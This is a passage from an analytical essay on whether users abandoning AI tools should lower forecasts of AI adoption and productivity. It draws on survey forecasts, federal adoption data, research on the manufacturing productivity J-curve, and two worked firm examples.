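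Forecasts of economic growth are harder to sort. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) asked academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. It calls such predictions "joint forecasts" of what AI will be able to do and how far it will spread. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. Since they expected much better AI but little extra growth, they had presumably already allowed for a lot of friction.

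Some of that friction may be abandonment, but the published medians don't separate it out. If the medians include no abandonment, and abandonment removed 30% of the extra half point, growth would be 2.35% instead of 2.5%. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from something other than their views on how fast AI would develop. Experts who agree about the technology can therefore still disagree about how much the economy will gain, possibly because they make different assumptions about who will keep using it.

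The premise is true of forecasts that start from sign-ups or capability, but mostly false of those that start from current use or spending. A forecaster can usually tell which kind she has by checking whether the starting figure would drop if a million users quit tomorrow.

### How past forecasts have done

If forecasters regularly forgot about abandonment, their predictions of AI use should regularly have been too high. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper on American firms' six-month expectations, is the longest test. It found that AI use at first grew more slowly than firms had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at close to the expected rate.

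The early shortfall could mean that firms overlooked abandonment, but it could just as easily mean that they started using AI later than they expected. In the later period, reported use exceeded the forecasts. The Census Bureau's change of question could explain part of that excess, because some firms gave their forecast under the old wording and their result under the new one.

According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, firms' predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, with large differences between industries. A prediction of no change would also have been off by about 2 points, because reported use rose by 3.9 points in the year before the question changed, or about 2 points every six months.

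Other evidence suggests that firms' forecasts had some predictive value. EIG, an American research group, found that firms correctly anticipated a change in the pace of adoption in early 2025. According to a Federal Reserve note, around 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and use at the end of June was in line with this. In the winter of 2025–26, firms expected use to rise from 18% to 22% within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Use reached just over 21% in the second quarter. However, firms in finance and in professional and technical services underestimated adoption, according to TechInformed.

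This record gives no reason to lower firms' short-term forecasts by a standard amount to account for abandonment. But it covers only six months at a time, so it is little help in judging forecasts for 2030.

In an October 2026 review of a wider group of forecasters, Todd finds that nearly all of them expected too little from AI over the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were furthest off. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

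| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
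| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Scoring these forecasts in October makes them slightly more likely to look too low than too high, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can already have been exceeded, but can't be shown to be too high until January. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. But the gap between 32% and 94% is too wide for the timing to matter much, and the forecast about work tasks had already reached its deadline.

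Of the five measures, work tasks are also the one abandonment would affect most directly, and actual use beat the forecast by about 40%. Todd thinks a prediction of 12% by 2027 could still come true. The Harvard tracker's share of work hours, a related measure, fell from 6.3% in May 2026 to 5.3% in August, so use would have to roughly double to reach 12%.

*AI 2027* is an exception to the pattern of low forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, so one year of the scenario would take about 18 months. By July they had raised the estimate to around 75%. But revenue ran ahead of the scenario. Todd reports that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65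 billion. If the forecast had gone wrong because customers gave up on AI, revenue should have fallen short.

None of this shows that AI has made the economy more productive. A benchmark score measures whether a model can solve set problems, but a company gains only if it has such problems and acts on the answers. Revenue is better evidence, because firms don't usually keep paying for something they think is worthless. But $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output. Even if customers received benefits worth three times what they paid, their net gain would be under 0.2% of world output, and statisticians would struggle to detect it. Todd and most other forecasters, including people who had been far too cautious about benchmarks, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

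Firms are also worse at predicting what AI will do for them than at predicting whether they will use it. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. Productivity grew relatively fast in industries where firms had mainly wanted to expand their goods or services. Where firms had wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output didn't fall by a statistically significant amount, though industries did use more capital and buy fewer outside services. These were older forms of AI, and industry-wide data can hide many successes or failures at individual firms.

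More recent estimates are mixed. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels) found that AI was associated with higher productivity if its wider effects were assumed to begin in 2022, but the result weakened with a different starting date. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* (Makridis, Highfill and Samuels) found that output had grown faster since 2020 in state-level industries where more workers reported using AI, but the pattern disappeared when the Census Bureau's figures for whole industries were used instead. The link may also exist because growing industries have more money to spend on AI.

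So a forecaster who accepts that AI is improving and selling faster than almost anyone expected can still have little evidence about whether low retention, or anything else, will limit its effect on productivity.

### Whether the gains depend on the people who leave

Some gains need nearly everyone to take part, like the insurer's merger of two departments. Employees also have knowledge that managers and machines lack. In old American factories that adopted AI, productivity fell partly because they dropped routines that let ordinary workers review results and know their targets. If staff who lose interest in AI also stop reporting problems, the loss can be much greater than the minutes each of them used to save.

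However, the people who leave are often those who gained least, as with the Kenyan farmers who moved in and out of hybrid maize. An AI agent can also keep working after they leave. Some gains also reach people who never used AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that factories without AI were about 40% more productive per worker if they belonged to firms that used it in other plants. The method probably exaggerates this gain, but the gain doesn't depend on workers in the factories without AI continuing to use it.

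This makes the premise the least certain of the five. It is most plausible where AI helps individuals with work that colleagues must then pick up, and least plausible where AI handles a complete process. Forecasts of how many people use AI are different, because each person who stops using it lowers the total, however little AI did for them.

### Slow reorganisation

People who doubt fast forecasts have a better argument than user fatigue. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They separate four stages: inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting people to use it, and changing organisations, laws and habits to suit it. They argue that different things limit the speed of each stage, so faster invention doesn't shorten the later ones by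 much.

Electricity shows why the last stage can take so long. According to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, American factories began to switch from steam in the 1890s, but electricity didn't overtake steam until around 1920, and the change wasn't complete until the 1940s. At first, many owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. Owners who waited hadn't tired of electricity, but they had a building full of equipment that still ran.

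Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list the speed limits he has in mind, including unreliable products, learning curves, safety, organisational change, and laws and norms. The list does not include users giving up. The 2025 guide comes closest to discussing fatigue when it observes that new AI features now reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, and mostly decide not to. Making these decisions could well be tiring, but Narayanan and Kapoor use the observation to explain why AI seems to be spreading faster than it is.

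Most of Todd's evidence doesn't count against their view, because they never predicted that AI would stop improving. In the guide, they say that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their thesis. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published in November, still holds that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, allows for one exception, a break in the trend such as AI that improves itself.

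Narayanan reported in his slides that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Assuming that each hour of work with AI saves a quarter of an hour, this implied a rise in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%. The Harvard tracker's latest figures are higher, at 5.3% to 6.3% of work hours, and would give a rise of about 1.3% to 1.6% on the same assumption. Those gains are above his range but still far from transforming the economy, and they depend on people using the time they save to produce more.

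A related argument explains why measured productivity might fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a technology that needs new processes, it immediately spends money and staff time on redesigning work, training people and fixing what breaks, but the benefits appear years later. Part of the fall is a measurement problem, because the accounts record the hours spent on redesign but not the value of the better process. The fall can also be real, because a half-rebuilt process works badly.

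McElheran and colleagues looked for the J-curve in American manufacturing using Census data from 2017 and 2021, before chatbots. The AI they studied included machine vision, speech recognition and software that predicts when equipment will fail. Across about 28,500 plants, those with AI use one standard deviation higher were 1.3% less productive than similar plants. In a second dataset of about 55,000 firms, AI use was associated with a fall in productivity of around 2% between 2012 and 2017.

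They also report a much larger loss of 44%, based on comparing plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise with plants whose managers didn't. This estimate applies to plants that used AI heavily only because they had that expertise, about 3% of the sample, so it shouldn't be applied to a typical adopter. It is also imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 13% to 65%.

As their productivity fell, plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. At plants at least 25 years old, giving up established management routines accounted for about half of the lost productivity. In this study, then, the abandonment that mattered most was of the old way of working, which plants gave up while they were still learning the new one.

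From 2017 to 2021, the firms that had used AI early grew faster than others in sales, jobs and output per worker. But the gains were small. The extra sales growth equaled less than a fifth of the sales these firms had lost by 2017, though the two estimates aren't strictly comparable. The later figures also leave out firms that closed, which makes the recovery look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues couldn't say when the average firm's gains would exceed its losses.

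Fatigue seems to have done little to slow the adoption of AI in plants. When plant managers were asked what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 43% cited cost, 28% said they had no use for it, 12% cited a lack of expertise and 9% cited employees' attitudes. Those attitudes could include fatigue, but also distrust or fear of losing their jobs. In a survey taken today, when office workers use AI all day, more respondents might well cite attitudes.

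Abandonment could still make a J-curve worse, because firms that quit at the bottom have already lost output and miss the later gains. Suppose 100 firms each lose 2% of a year's output in each of two years, then gain 3% in each of the next three. After five years, the average firm is ahead by 5% of a year's output. If 30 of them quit after the second year, the average falls to 2.3%, which removes more than half of the net gain. The loss would be smaller if the firms that quit would never have recovered.

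A forecaster who already assumes slow reorganisation should be careful about lowering the forecast again for abandonment. When a nurse stops using an AI tool because it doesn't connect to the hospital's records, the cause is that the hospital hasn't reorganised. A forecast that assumes hospitals will take ten years to adapt probably already includes the effect of her stopping.

### Two firms

A distributor gives an AI assistant to its 100 office staff, and each of them saves an hour a week. Within a year, 40 have stopped using it. The firm has also set up an agent to process its 2,000 weekly invoices, which used to take clerks six minutes each, or 200 hours a week. The clerks now check one invoice in ten, which takes 20 hours.

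| Hours saved per week | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 100 | 60 |
| Invoice agent | 0 | 180 |
| Total | 100 | 240 |

The first two premises hold at this firm, and a survey of its staff would show AI use falling by 40%. Applying that loss to the original forecast of 100 hours saved gives 60, a quarter of the actual 240. A forecaster who had foreseen the agent but assumed that nobody would drop the assistant would have predicted 280 hours, 40 too many. Abandonment reduced the firm's possible saving by about 14%, because most of the saving didn't depend on the people who stopped using the assistant. The firm still has to keep its clerks checking properly, and the 240 hours raise productivity only if it finds other useful work for the clerks or pays for fewer hours.

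At a consultancy with 200 employees, management orders everyone to use AI each week, and 90% do. A year later the firm produces the same reports for the same fees, with the same number of people working the same hours. A forecaster who assumed that each of the 180 users saved two hours a week would predict a saving of 360 hours a week. The actual saving is zero, and adjusting the forecast for abandonment would not have corrected it, because none of the users stopped using AI.

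The second firm is plausible. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity, and their own use of AI averaged only an hour and a half a week. Employees at the consultancy may be opening the tool only because someone is tracking their use, or they may save time on drafts and then lose it waiting for the same three partners to approve them.

If the consultancy dropped the order and weekly use fell from 90% to 30%, a deployment forecast for the firm would have to fall by two-thirds, but its economic forecast would not change. The firm could instead be at the bottom of a J-curve, and dropping the order would then lose it a later gain. A visitor could get a fair idea of which is true by asking what has changed besides the software. If the partners have redesigned how reports move through the firm, the poor year may be an investment, but if every report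 still goes through the same people in the same sequence, the firm hasn't yet made the changes that could produce a gain.
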